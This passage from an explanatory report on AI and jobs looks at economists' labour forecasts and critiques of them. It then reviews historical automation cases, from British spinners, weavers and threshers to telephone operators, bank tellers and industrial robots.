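An overall forecast should be roughly the average of the forecasts for each scenario, weighted by how likely the scenarios are. For the economists' overall participation forecast of 58.3 percent in 2050 to be consistent with the others, their forecast under moderate progress would have to be about 58.5 percent:

0.386 × 59.2 + 0.474 × 58.5 + 0.14 × 55.0 ≈ 58.3

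That is between the slow and rapid forecasts, where it should be. Medians don't combine exactly like averages, so this is only a rough check, but it shows no obvious contradiction in the group's answers.

Depending on the question, between 11 and 21 percent of the economists did give ranges of uncertainty that contradicted each other. For example, if an economist gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance and thinks that participation would then have an even chance of falling below 50 percent, the overall chance of such a fall must be at least 10 percent. The economist can't also be 95 percent sure that it won't happen. People who make this mistake are probably leaving rapid progress out of their overall forecast.

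Forecasts can pass these tests and still be implausible. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every clerical worker and paralegal by 2030, yet the economists expected white-collar workers to make up roughly 20 percent of the labour force in 2050, about the same as in 2025. They also expected unemployment of only 6 percent.

One defence is that the scenarios describe what AI can do, and companies may be slow to use it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, reports that economists pointed to the decades it took for electricity, cars and personal computers to raise productivity. They also expected shortages of energy and chips. Their growth forecasts fit this view, at 3.5 percent a year under rapid progress and 2.5 percent overall. If machines quickly took over most present work and people moved to new work, output should grow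 much faster than that.

The two forecasts are therefore compatible if companies remain slow to replace people for 20 years after AI can do the work at no greater cost. But in the rapid scenario the economists also expected generative AI (software that produces content such as text and images) to assist with 62 percent of working hours by 2050. So they expected people to use AI widely while it replaced relatively few of them. That could happen if customers insisted on human workers, if laws required them, or if people kept a comparative advantage in enough tasks, but slow adoption alone doesn't explain it.

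The economists were also much less certain than the medians suggest. Karger and colleagues combined the economists' individual ranges and found about a one in seven chance that participation would be below 45 percent in 2050 under rapid progress. It would be misleading to cite the survey as showing that economists have ruled out mass job loss.

### Does economic training mislead people about AI?

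Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that studying economics makes people worse at thinking about AGI. Economists class AI as capital rather than labour because it isn't human. But an AI that could learn a new trade or found a company would behave more like labour than like a factory machine. Byrnes also objects to using economic growth to measure how much the world has changed, and to assuming that parties will trade peacefully when one of them might become strong enough to take what it wants.

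Jan Kulveit, who also works on AI safety, argues that because economic models reduce the world to a few quantities and equations, their conclusions depend heavily on what economists leave out. Most models assume that only people consume, that their preferences are fairly stable and that a state enforces property rights. These assumptions work well today but might fail if AI systems could own property or easily change what people want. In Kulveit's example, an analysis depends on ten assumptions, each 60 percent likely to hold. The chance that all ten hold is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6 percent. However, this calculation treats the assumptions as independent, and it matters only if a single failure would overturn the conclusion.

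Defenders of economics reply that the two sides disagree about what AI will be able to do. An economist who expects AI to remain a tool for the next 20 years has no reason to model AI that founds companies, and many computer scientists expect the same. Byrnes accepts that position if economists state it openly, but he criticizes those who have never considered that AI could become more than a tool.

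The economist Tom Cunningham also thinks the disagreement is mainly about AI. But when Karger and colleagues split the variation in economists' long-run forecasts between different views about AI progress and different views about its economic effects, the views about economic effects mattered more. That weakens the defence but doesn't refute it, because the scenarios stop in 2030 and the long-run forecasts are for 2050. Two economists who both imagine rapid progress until 2030 may still disagree about what AI will be able to do in 2045, and Karger and colleagues would be counting that as a disagreement about economics.

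A more direct test is to compare economists with people who have different training:

| Median forecast for 2050 under rapid progress | Economists | AI company staff and policy researchers | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour force participation | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
| Annual economic growth | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

Economists expect almost the same job loss as the AI specialists do, and a bigger one than the public does. This suggests that studying economics hasn't made them overlook the danger to jobs, since they should then expect a much smaller loss than the others. Their growth forecast is the lowest, as Byrnes might have predicted. All the groups could still share a blind spot, and the survey may have contributed to one by showing participants historical data before they answered.

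### Wishful thinking, habit and caution

Wishful thinking is only one of several reasons an economist might underestimate job losses. Out of professional habit, they might use methods that have worked before without asking whether those methods suit the new case. Status quo bias might lead them to overestimate the chance that things will stay as they are. They might also move a forecast towards what colleagues consider respectable to protect their reputation. Wrongly predicting the end of paid work could make an economist look foolish for years, a risk they avoid by predicting 5 percent unemployment, because many colleagues would be wrong with them.

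The pattern of forecasts helps to distinguish these explanations. Someone who wanted a pleasant future would predict fast growth and few job losses. The economists in the survey expected modest growth. They also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of the country's wealth by 2050 if progress was rapid, up from 71 percent in 2023. They were cautious about the benefits of AI as well as the harm, which looks more like habit, status quo bias or a sound belief that technology spreads slowly than wishful thinking, though wishful thinking could still affect individual economists.

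A status quo bias is harder to tell from good judgement. Predicting little change is usually right, and the superforecasters, who have been right unusually often about other subjects, gave similar answers. But their record comes mostly from short-term political questions, and they may not be as accurate about the economy of 2050. Reputational caution would be easier to detect. If economists predict larger losses in anonymous surveys than in articles under their own names, they are probably holding back in public.

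### Errors that make forecasts too gloomy

The economist Bryan Caplan uses the term make-work bias for the tendency to underestimate the benefits of saving labour. A person with this bias would look at the decline of farm work and see only the lost jobs. The bias could make people worry too much about AI, but the concept isn't evidence that they do. Caplan identifies such biases largely by comparing the public's views with economists', and economists might be wrong in this debate.

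People also hear more about layoffs than about hiring. By late May, technology companies had announced more than 115,000 layoffs in 2026, according to Rogelberg. American employers lay off or fire around 20 million people a year, or about 8 million in five months. Even if all the technology layoffs were American, they would amount to 1.4 percent of the usual five-month total. Axios cites an estimate by LinkedIn's chief economist that AI had led to 1.3 million new job postings, but those appeared one at a time at many companies, and few made the news.

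This doesn't always make people too pessimistic, because some bad news is also hard to see. If a law firm stops recruiting graduates and doesn't replace people who leave, nobody announces a layoff. Someone who judged the labour market by headlines would miss those lost opportunities as well as the new jobs.

Shiller worries that gloomy stories can spread and become self-fulfilling. In a June 2026 New York Times essay, which Roytburg describes, he argues that people who expect to lose their jobs spend less, so businesses sell less and may dismiss workers whom no machine could replace. He compares this with the Great Depression. Only about 2 percent of American households owned shares when the stock market crashed in 1929, and Shiller blames the depth of the slump on people who suddenly became unsure of their future income and stopped spending. He also recalls that journalists called the 1957–58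 downturn the "Automation Recession", although economists later regarded it as an ordinary recession.

The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence that it is happening now is limited. Shiller cites reports that fear of AI is contributing to record low consumer confidence. He also cites a study that found a 1935 radio address by President Roosevelt raised spending more in cities where more people could hear it. The study supports the claim that a leader's words can affect spending, but it doesn't measure the effect of stories about AI. Shiller also appeals to technology leaders to stop frightening people, but a forecast can be harmful and still be accurate.

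If he is right, unemployment could rise after a frightening forecast even though AI had replaced hardly anyone, and the forecaster would seem to have been right. McCrory's comparison of workers whose tasks AI often automates with other workers would help expose the mistake, because waiters and shop assistants also lose work when frightened households spend less.

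## What machinery did to British textile and farm workers, 1770 to 1850

Britain was the first country to mechanise its textile industry, and both sides of the current debate cite what happened to its workers. Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, calls the women who lost their work spinning yarn at home "a cautionary tale for the future of employment". ITIF (2020) cites the same period to answer people who doubt that new technology helps the average worker.

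### The Luddites

The Luddites, who took their name from an invented leader called Ned Ludd, were mostly skilled textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. Their grievances differed by region. The knitters of Nottinghamshire and the neighbouring counties did not object to machinery as such, since they made stockings on knitting frames themselves. They broke the frames of employers who cut pay, hired untrained workers, or made cheap stockings by cutting up and sewing wide sheets of knitted fabric. The knitters said these stockings fell apart and gave the trade a bad name. In Yorkshire, jobs were the main issue. Croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, attacked the gig mills and shearing frames that could finish cloth without them. In Lancashire and Cheshire in 1812, crowds who were also angry about the price of food attacked factories that used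 power looms.

Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected counties. A special court at York had 17 men hanged in January 1813. The knitters had also asked Parliament to regulate their trade, and the House of Commons passed a bill in 1812, but the House of Lords rejected it. The last large raid, on a lace factory in Loughborough, took place in June 1816.

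The Luddites complained about their own pay, products and trades. Unions were illegal, so breaking frames was one of the few ways they could put pressure on an employer. People often cite the Luddites as wrongly predicting that machines would leave everyone without work, but most of them made no such prediction. Later growth in national employment therefore doesn't show that they were wrong.

### The hand spinners

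Machinery changed spinning first. According to Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), turning 100 pounds of raw cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s. By about 1795, the best machines had cut that to 300 hours.

Schneider estimates that hand spinning employed about 700,000 people in Britain around 1770, or 8 percent of the population. Nearly all were women and children. Many also did farm work and spun when there was nothing else to do. Factories paid roughly twice as much in the 1790s, but few hand spinners could take the new jobs. Humphries and Schneider (2018) explain in *Stranded spinsters* that women had spun at home all over the country, while the early mills stood beside rivers in a few, often isolated, places. The mills also had little work for men, so whole families had no reason to move there, and many owners took on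 orphans instead. By 1851 less than 1 percent of the population held the new factory jobs, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

No national unemployment figures exist for this period, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources, including a government survey of poor relief in 1834. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied, 14 percent had no work for women and 34 percent had little or irregular work. Some parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked. Schneider also looked at places that the writer Arthur Young had described around 1770. At that time, women spun in more than 40 percent of them, and only one place had little or irregular work. By 1834 none of these places reported spinning, and half reported little or irregular work for women.

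Farms were also hiring fewer people in these decades, so machines were not the only cause. Most of the women who spun in 1770 had died by 1834, so the survey can't show what became of them. It does show that in many places nothing had replaced spinning for their daughters and granddaughters, which is worse for the optimists' case. A modern unemployment rate might have missed much of this, because many of these women had probably stopped looking for paid work.

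### The handloom weavers

The cheap yarn went to weavers, who until about 1820 worked almost entirely on handlooms, mostly at home. The trade was easy to learn, and thousands took it up, including many former spinners. In the early nineteenth century, one in ten British men wove cotton, and they earned two or three times as much as a labourer (Allen 2016, *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*). The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, quoted by Acemoglu and Johnson, wrote that this example led many economists of the day to expect machinery to be just as painless everywhere. But in the Cotswold villages that the journalist William Cobbett visited in the 1820s, the spinning had gone and no weaving boom had followed.

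The boom did not last for the weavers either. Acemoglu and Johnson give these figures for the cotton industry, in old pence, of which there were 240 to the pound:

| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Their weekly pay | 240 pence | 99 pence |
| Factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |
| Their weekly pay | 121 pence | 124 pence |

In 14 years the number of jobs rose by a third, while average pay across the industry fell by almost half, from 200 pence to 108. Someone who looked only at employment would have thought the industry was thriving. According to figures cited in Crafts (2020), *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, a weaver's weekly pay fell from 276 pence at its peak in 1805 to 75 pence in 1830, and only 43,000 handloom weavers were left by 1850.

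Power looms can't explain most of the fall in handloom weavers' pay before 1820, though they are usually blamed for it. Britain had 14,150 power looms in 1820. Even if each did the work of two handloom weavers, they replaced only about 28,000 people in a trade of 240,000, and pay had already fallen by 59 percent. Overcrowding probably caused much of the fall, since 56,000 more people were weaving by hand than in 1806. Power looms became decisive later, as their number grew to at least 100,000 by 1833.

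Weavers had few other jobs to move to. Acemoglu and Johnson point out that cotton factories did not grow fast enough to employ them and that no other industry nearby was booming. Some weavers also disliked factory discipline so much that they accepted lower pay to avoid it.

Allen argues that handloom weavers' prosperity brought the power loom into use. The first commercially successful model, from 1803, passed the shuttle across the cloth about 35 times a minute, allowing for stoppages, while a good handloom weaver managed 65. It could still compete because factories ran for longer hours and paid women less than handloom weavers earned. With a new machine for preparing the yarn, one woman and an assistant could also run two looms. Allen calculates that, at handloom weavers' earnings between 1800 and 1814, a loom needed only 36 to 38 passes a minute to attract investors. If the weavers had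 earned no more than building labourers, it would have needed about 64, a speed that looms did not reach until 1822. If Allen is right, inventors had a reason to build the power loom because weavers were well paid in jobs that an earlier machine had created.

### The threshers

Farm labourers earned up to half of their winter income by threshing, or beating grain from the harvested crop with hand-held flails. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and more farmers bought one after 1810 as prices fell. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began the Swing riots, named after the fictitious Captain Swing who signed their threatening letters. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, count more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on officials. The courts passed 252 death sentences, of which 19 were carried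 out.

To test whether the machines caused the riots, Caprettini and Voth searched regional newspapers and farm surveys for threshing machines and mapped them across 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 percent of the others. Because that comparison could mislead, for example if farmers who feared riots avoided buying machines, Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which was hard to grow on Britain's heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many recorded machines as parishes with no heavy soil, and fewer than half as many riots. Before 1830 there had been no such difference in unrest.

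By this method, each recorded machine led to about 6.5 extra riots, compared with about 0.4 in the simpler analysis. The larger number overstates the effect of each machine because the records miss most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised machines in only 36 of those. If the records include about one machine in nine everywhere, the effect is closer to 0.7 riots per actual machine, which is still large compared with the average of 0.3 riots per parish. The method also assumes that growing wheat led to riots only through the machines, which is plausible but impossible to prove.

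The effect on employment was smaller. Caprettini and Voth put winter unemployment at 7.6 percent where machines had spread and 5.5 percent elsewhere. The average winter rate in their data is 12.8 percent, so these two figures probably measure the rise from summer to winter. Either way, the difference is about two percentage points.

Machines had only a third as much effect on riots in the half of parishes closer to an industrial town. Caprettini and Voth suggest that labourers there could leave for other work, though this part of their analysis doesn't use the soil comparison and is less certain.

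### Engels' pause

Weavers and threshers could have lost while other workers gained. To see whether workers as a whole gained, economic historians compare output per worker with the real wage, meaning pay adjusted for inflation. Allen (2009) reports in *Engels' pause* that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage rose by only 12 percent. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in an 1845 book.

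The wage figure is an estimate of manual workers' average earnings divided by an index of their cost of living. To see who received the rest, Allen calculated total wages by multiplying the real wage by the number of workers, and total rent by multiplying the rent of land by the area under cultivation. He then subtracted both from national output and counted the remainder as profit. By this method, labour's share of national income fell from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to about 50 percent by the middle of the nineteenth, while the share of profits rose from 20 percent to over 40 percent.

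In Allen's explanation, the new inventions raised the demand for machines and buildings, which raised the return on owning them. Owners saved and invested part of their growing profits, and by mid-century there was enough capital for wages to rise along with output. Other historians blame the earlier wage stagnation on bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept imported grain expensive until 1846. Allen replies that his model reproduces both the stagnation and the later growth without these factors. That makes his explanation plausible, but a model can fit the data and still leave out a cause that mattered.

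Crafts repeated the comparison with newer estimates of output and found a smaller gap:

| 1770 = 100 | Output per worker | Pay, adjusted for workers' cost of living | Pay, adjusted for the price of British output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 113.8 | 109.3 | 104.2 |
| 1820 | 115.9 | 111.6 | 112.2 |
| 1840 | 143.9 | 127.1 | 139.8 |
| 1850 | 154.3 | 148.9 | 165.3 |

The last two columns use the same money wages and differ only in the prices. Suppose pay rises by 20 percent, food and rent rise by 10 percent, and the price of cloth stays the same. A weaver can then buy about 9 percent more food and housing, but costs the employer 20 percent more relative to the cloth. Crafts argues that labour's share depends on the second comparison, and calculates it from a starting point of 55.8 percent in 1800. For 1840 this gives:

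55.8 × (139.8 / 104.2) / (143.9 / 113.8) ≈ 59.2 percent

Allen's figure for that date is 49 percent. Allen and Crafts therefore agree that workers' living standards rose more slowly than output per worker until about 1840, but they disagree about who benefited. Crafts finds that profits grew at the expense of landowners' rents. Other estimates of the real wage are even more favourable. The economic historian Gregory Clark estimates that it grew by 46.5 percent between 1780 and 1840, which would mean there was no pause, though neither Allen nor Crafts prefers his wage data.

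Average earnings also leave out people who lost all their income. *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023) dates the effects of the spinners' losses from the 1780s to at least the mid-1830s, and argues that any account of living standards in the period must include unemployment.

On the most favourable reading, industrial growth kept wages from falling as the population rose. The population grew by 1.13 percent a year between 1770 and 1820, three times as fast as before. Crafts cites estimates that the older economy could support growth of only about 0.5 percent a year without wages falling. By 1820 Britain had 35 percent more people than that rate would have produced, and in earlier times each extra 1 percent had lowered real wages by about 0.7 percent. Wages should therefore have fallen by about a quarter, but they rose by 12 percent. This is a good argument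 that workers as a group would have been poorer without industrial growth, but the average gain did not help weavers whose pay had fallen by more than half.

### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, had made a fortune on the stock exchange. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labor". Two years later he added a chapter to the third edition of his main work to say that he had been wrong.

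Ricardo, in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, first sets out his old view. Suppose machines let the same workers make four times as many stockings, but people want only twice as many. Some workers must leave the trade. Ricardo had assumed that the capital that used to pay them would still exist, and that its owner would use it to hire them for other work, because people's desire for goods other than food has no limit. The St. Louis Fed makes much the same argument about infinite wants.

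His mistake, he writes, was to suppose that whenever the income of owners rises, the total output that supports workers must rise too. He gives the example of a capitalist who has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and equipment and £13,000 pays workers to produce food and other necessities. One year the capitalist has half of the workers build a machine instead:

| | Before | Year the machine is built | Afterwards |
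|---|---|---|---|
| Paid in wages | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Machine built | – | £7,500 | – |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

In Ricardo's example, a capitalist ends the year in which his machine is built with £7,500 worth of necessities. He keeps £2,000 as profit, which leaves £5,500 for wages. The machine is worth £7,500, so he is as rich as before, but the demand for labour has fallen by more than half. Ricardo concludes that the workers' belief that machinery often harms them "is not founded on prejudice and error".

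Ricardo argued that cheaper goods would let owners save more and that those savings would in time employ people again. He added that in practice inventions spread gradually, and he did not conclude that the harm to workers would be permanent. He also did not conclude that governments should discourage machines, because capital that could not buy machinery in England would go abroad and employ nobody at home. He did expect the demand for labour to grow more slowly than capital.

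Ricardo's example depends on the special assumption that building the machine takes workers away from producing the goods that wages buy. The economist Nassau Senior replied in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830) that machinery could lower general wages, but in only two cases, Ricardo's and that of a machine that uses up more of the goods workers need than it produces.

Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably changed Ricardo's mind. He had rejected a similar argument from the writer John Barton in 1817, but in 1819 he joined a parliamentary committee on poor relief, where he would have heard much about low wages. Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026), a summary of their research, presents the weavers' influence as fact, but Ricardo's chapter on machinery never mentions handloom weavers and uses only invented examples. Ricardo gave up a view that was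 comfortable for a man of his class and explained his error in print. He had no obvious self-interest in changing his mind, and new evidence had arrived, so this looks more like honest revision than Altman's change of tone does.

### How far this history supports the claim

Total employment grew. Acemoglu and Johnson find that jobs increased across a wide range of industries and that there was no mass unemployment, even though the population was growing quickly. Office and other lower-middle-class work expanded too. By Crafts's figures, the share of families in that class rose from 8.6 percent in 1798 to 15.4 percent in 1846. Hand spinners were a large exception. Schneider thinks economic historians overlooked them partly because women's work left fewer records.

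Many displaced workers did not recover, although no records follow large numbers of individual weavers or spinners through their lives. A man who took up the handloom at 20 in 1800 and stayed with it was 50 in 1830, when the work paid about a quarter of what it had in 1805. The trade lost some 200,000 people between 1834 and 1850. Some must have found better work, but others must have grown old and died without their children taking over the loom.

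Workers who kept their jobs waited a generation or more for the gains. Even on Clark's figures, real wages across the economy hardly rose until well into the 1810s, some 40 years after the first spinning factories. On the figures Allen prefers, they hardly rose until the mid to late 1820s. Acemoglu and Johnson think prosperity became widespread only after about 1850.

They give two reasons for the eventual improvement. Railways and heavy industry created new tasks in areas such as design, repair and clerical work, and workers gained the power to claim a share of the profits. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and workers could not legally bargain as a group in the early decades. Crafts puts more weight on slow productivity growth, since output per worker grew by less than 0.4 percent a year before 1830, which left little to share. New tasks, faster productivity growth, cheaper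 food and stronger unions all came within a few decades of one another, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

Crafts warns against treating the period as a precedent for a sudden shock from labour-saving machines. If that is right, optimists can't rely on it either, because output per worker took 60 years to rise by a quarter, and workers might fare differently if machines improved much faster. In a letter of June 1821, Ricardo wrote that if machinery could do all the work that people did, there would be no demand for labour. In the book he expected some demand to remain because "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men". The spinning machine, the power loom and the thresher all needed people to work them, so their history can't show what would happen to workers if machines no longer did.

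## What twentieth-century automation did to workers and occupations

Researchers have no records with which to follow most of the weavers and spinners through their lives, but they have traced many twentieth-century workers individually. These studies help explain why people draw opposite conclusions about the same machine. An occupation can grow while young people lose their route into it, and newcomers can find other work in the same cities where workers replaced by the machine did not.

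### Telephone operators

In the early 1920s AT&T, the main American telephone company, was the country's largest employer, and about half its staff were operators. They connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Most were white, American-born women aged 25 or under, a group in which about one in 25 workers was an operator.

Manual switching became harder as the network grew. An exchange with 100 customers has 4,950 possible connections, and one with 10,000 has almost 50 million. From 1917 AT&T's engineers recommended machines for large cities that let customers dial local calls themselves. Preparing an exchange took two or three years, but the changeover took only a few minutes.

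In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used the fact that similar cities switched to dial telephones at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross dated the switches from AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages, then compared 261 cities that switched by 1940 with almost 2,600 that did not. All the cities had 100,000 people or fewer in 1920.

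Such a comparison would be misleading if AT&T had automated mainly where workers were scarce, because displaced operators would have found new jobs easily in those cities. But a city's size explained where AT&T automated far better than its labour market did. Young women's employment had also followed similar trends in both groups of cities before automation.

After a switch, the number of young women working as operators in a city fell at once by 50 to 80 percent. The national totals looked much less alarming:

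| | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators in the telephone industry | 134,600 | 182,000 | 152,700 |
| Operators in other industries | 5,700 | 22,800 | 41,200 |
| Young, white, American-born women, as a share of operators in the telephone industry | 68.5% | 59.2% | 27.8% |

The total number of telephone operators was a poor measure of the harm automation did. By 1930 almost a third of AT&T's telephones had dials, yet the telephone industry employed 35 percent more operators than in 1920. In 1940 the total number of operators, including those at hotel, hospital and company switchboards, was only 5 percent below its 1930 level, but the number of young, white, American-born women doing the job in the telephone industry had fallen by about 60 percent, from 108,000 to 42,000. Long-distance calls and other work that could not be automated went to more experienced women.

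#### The women who already had the job

Women are hard to trace between censuses because most changed their surname when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people attach census records to their family trees. They found 27,473 operators in the census ten years later, about one in six of those they looked for. For most of these operators, they also found working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhood, to account for other local changes.

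Operators whose city switched to dial were 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone operators ten years later, and about 4 points less likely to have any paid work. Women who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working, a drop equal to more than half of the operating jobs that this age group lost.

Those who still worked were in occupations that paid about 5 percent less than the occupations they would otherwise have been in. That figure uses the median pay of all women in each occupation, so it doesn't capture the lower pay of women who earned less than was usual for their new jobs.

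These averages also include many women who would have left anyway. Turnover was as high as 40 percent a year, according to AT&T memos, and only about four in ten of the women in the sample were working a decade later. The loss was much greater for a woman who had expected to make a career of the job. A government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities found that, a year later, 18 were back with the telephone company, 33 worked in other industries, and 27 were in neither group. Many of the women had been unemployed for a time and then took lower pay.

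#### The women who came after them

Women who reached working age after the switch did better. Among white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the share working as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, while the share with any job barely changed (up 0.03 points). The estimate for overall employment has a margin of error of about 0.8 points, so employment could have fallen by as much as operator jobs did, though that is unlikely.

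Among those who worked, the mix of jobs changed:

| Change after the switch | Aged 16–20 | Aged 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Share working as telephone operators | −1.88 points | −1.16 points |
| Share working as typists or secretaries | +0.49 points | +0.55 points |
| Share working in restaurants | +1.20 points | +0.44 points |
| Typical pay of their occupations | −1.9% | −0.2% |

The older group largely avoided a loss of pay, while more of the teenagers ended up waiting tables.

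Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that the new jobs arose because employers found new uses for the young women who were now available. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in industries that had not previously employed secretaries in the same city. This evidence is indirect, since nobody recorded why each firm hired. Cheaper telephone service can't explain the new jobs, because telephone companies typically raised their prices after a switch to dialling, which saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone per year. Wages don't seem to have fallen, but the data are too rough to rule out a drop of 10 percent.

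The recovery also depended on economic conditions. In the cities that suffered most at the start of the Great Depression, young women's employment fell after the switch. Young women who would earlier have become operators also benefited from the growth of office work. White-collar jobs employed about 20 percent of working women outside farming in 1900 and nearly 50 percent in 1950. A technology that automated much of office work at once would leave young people with fewer alternative jobs.

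### Bank tellers

Optimists cite bank tellers more often than telephone operators. The number of American tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School, even though banks installed hundreds of thousands of cash machines.

The economist James Bessen (2015) reports in *Toil and Technology* that the average urban bank branch went from 20 tellers to 13 between 1988 and 2004, because machines handled much of the cash. This made branches cheaper to run, and banks competed for customers by opening more of them, so the number of urban branches grew by 43 percent. The remaining tellers spent less time counting money and more time getting to know customers and selling them other services.

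Bessen's two figures allow a quick check:

(13 / 20) × 1.43 ≈ 0.93

The number of tellers in urban branches therefore fell by about 7 percent. The number of branches would have had to grow by 54 percent to keep it level. This supports Bessen's claim that teller jobs did not disappear, but not the stronger claim that cash machines created them. In these years Congress and the states relaxed limits on where banks could open branches, so some of the new branches would probably have opened without the machines. The doubling since 1970 is a poor measure of the machines' effect, because banks only began to install them rapidly in the mid-1990s.

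The story also continued after Bessen's figures stop:

| Year | Tellers in the United States |
|---|---|
| 2007 | 608,000 |
| 2010 | 560,000 |
| 2020 | 424,000 |
| 2025 | 339,000 |
| 2035 (official projection) | 295,000 |

These figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007*, its May 2020 estimates and two editions of its career handbook. The methods differ slightly, but too little to explain a fall of more than 40 percent.

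Cash machines had made each branch cheaper to run, but online and mobile banking gave customers less reason to visit one. The Richmond Fed (2025) reports that the number of branches peaked at more than 90,000 in 2010 and then fell by roughly 20,000. Tellers lost the protection that branch growth had given them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* (2026) also projects fewer tellers per branch, partly because one teller can serve customers at several branches by video.

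Forecasters anticipated the cause of the decline in teller jobs but underestimated its effect. The 2012 edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* said that branches would grow more slowly and that online banking would reduce demand for tellers. It still projected 567,300 tellers for 2020, about a third more than the actual number. The 2020 count dates from May, early in the pandemic, but the number kept falling afterwards.

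Automation therefore looks harmless to the trade in an account that ends in 2007 and harmful in one that ends in 2025. The decline had already begun when Bessen published his article in March 2015. According to FRED, the number of full-time tellers fell from 332,000 in 2010 to 284,000 in 2014. Bessen was right about what cash machines had done up to 2004, and he allowed that later technology might replace workers on a large scale, but people who still tell the story have less excuse than he did for leaving out the decline.

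But the decline doesn't show that tellers became unemployed. The Bureau expects 44,700 teller jobs to disappear between 2025 and 2035, or about 4,500 a year. It also expects banks to fill 26,800 vacancies a year left by tellers who change occupation, retire or otherwise stop working. These figures imply that about 31,000 tellers leave each year, so banks could shrink the occupation without dismissing anyone. The loss would then fall mainly on people who would otherwise have become tellers, and nobody would count them as displaced.

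### Industrial robots

Industrial robots are programmable machines that weld, paint, lift and assemble, and car factories use more of them than most other workplaces. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how these robots affected 722 American commuting zones (areas where most people both live and work) between 1990 and 2007.

Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries. If carmakers add 20 robots per thousand workers, an area's exposure rises by 2 robots per thousand workers where 10 percent of workers make cars, and by 0.2 where 1 percent do. They used European data to estimate the growth of robots in each industry, so that a boom or slump in an American industry would not distort the result.

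One more robot per thousand workers reduced an area's employment-to-population ratio by about 0.4 percentage points and its wages by about 0.8 percent, compared with areas that had no exposure. Other areas gained something, because robots made the goods they bought cheaper. After allowing for this, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that the national employment ratio fell by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. The national estimate is less certain than the local one because it depends on a model of trade between areas. Comparing areas shows only how much worse some did than others, not the total effect.

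The United States added roughly one robot per thousand workers over the period, which reduced employment by about 400,000 jobs, according to these estimates. That is a small share of national employment, but the losses were concentrated in manufacturing areas.

Graetz and Michaels reached a more favourable conclusion in *Robots at Work* (2018). They compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007, and estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth. They found no significant fall in total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of employment fell. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a comparison of areas includes losses that a comparison of industries mostly misses, such as those of restaurants that lose customers when a nearby car factory lays off workers.

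Germany had far more robots per worker than the United States. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues found that between 1994 and 2014 robots reduced manufacturing jobs in the German areas that used them most, but new jobs in business services made up for the loss. Robots did not make existing manufacturing workers more likely to lose their jobs, though many moved to a different occupation with the same employer. The reduction came entirely from factories hiring fewer young people.

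This is almost the reverse of what happened with telephone operators, where existing workers suffered and newcomers coped. German unions and works councils, which represent employees within a firm, may have encouraged employers to retrain people instead of dismissing them. AT&T could not easily retrain its operators when a switch removed most of a city's operating jobs within minutes. So who loses from automation seems to depend on employers and institutions as well as the machine. But German workers as a group did not share fully in the gains, since labour's share of income fell in the areas with the most robots.

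### What displaced workers earn afterwards

In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan used Pennsylvania records from the 1970s and 1980s to measure how far displaced workers' pay recovers. They followed workers who had spent at least six years with an employer and then left during a mass layoff, and compared them with similar workers who kept their jobs. More than five years later, the displaced workers still earned about 25 percent less than they would have otherwise.

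Automation did not cause all of those layoffs. Pennsylvania's steel industry was collapsing and the country went through two recessions, so new jobs were unusually hard to find. The study shows how much experienced workers can lose when they are laid off, but not how a typical machine affects the people who work with it.

In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin and colleagues compared workers in Sweden whose occupations later shrank with similar workers in other occupations. Between 1986 and 2013, those in the shrinking occupations lost only 2 to 5 percent of their total earnings on average, but those who had been the lowest paid in their occupation lost 8 to 11 percent.

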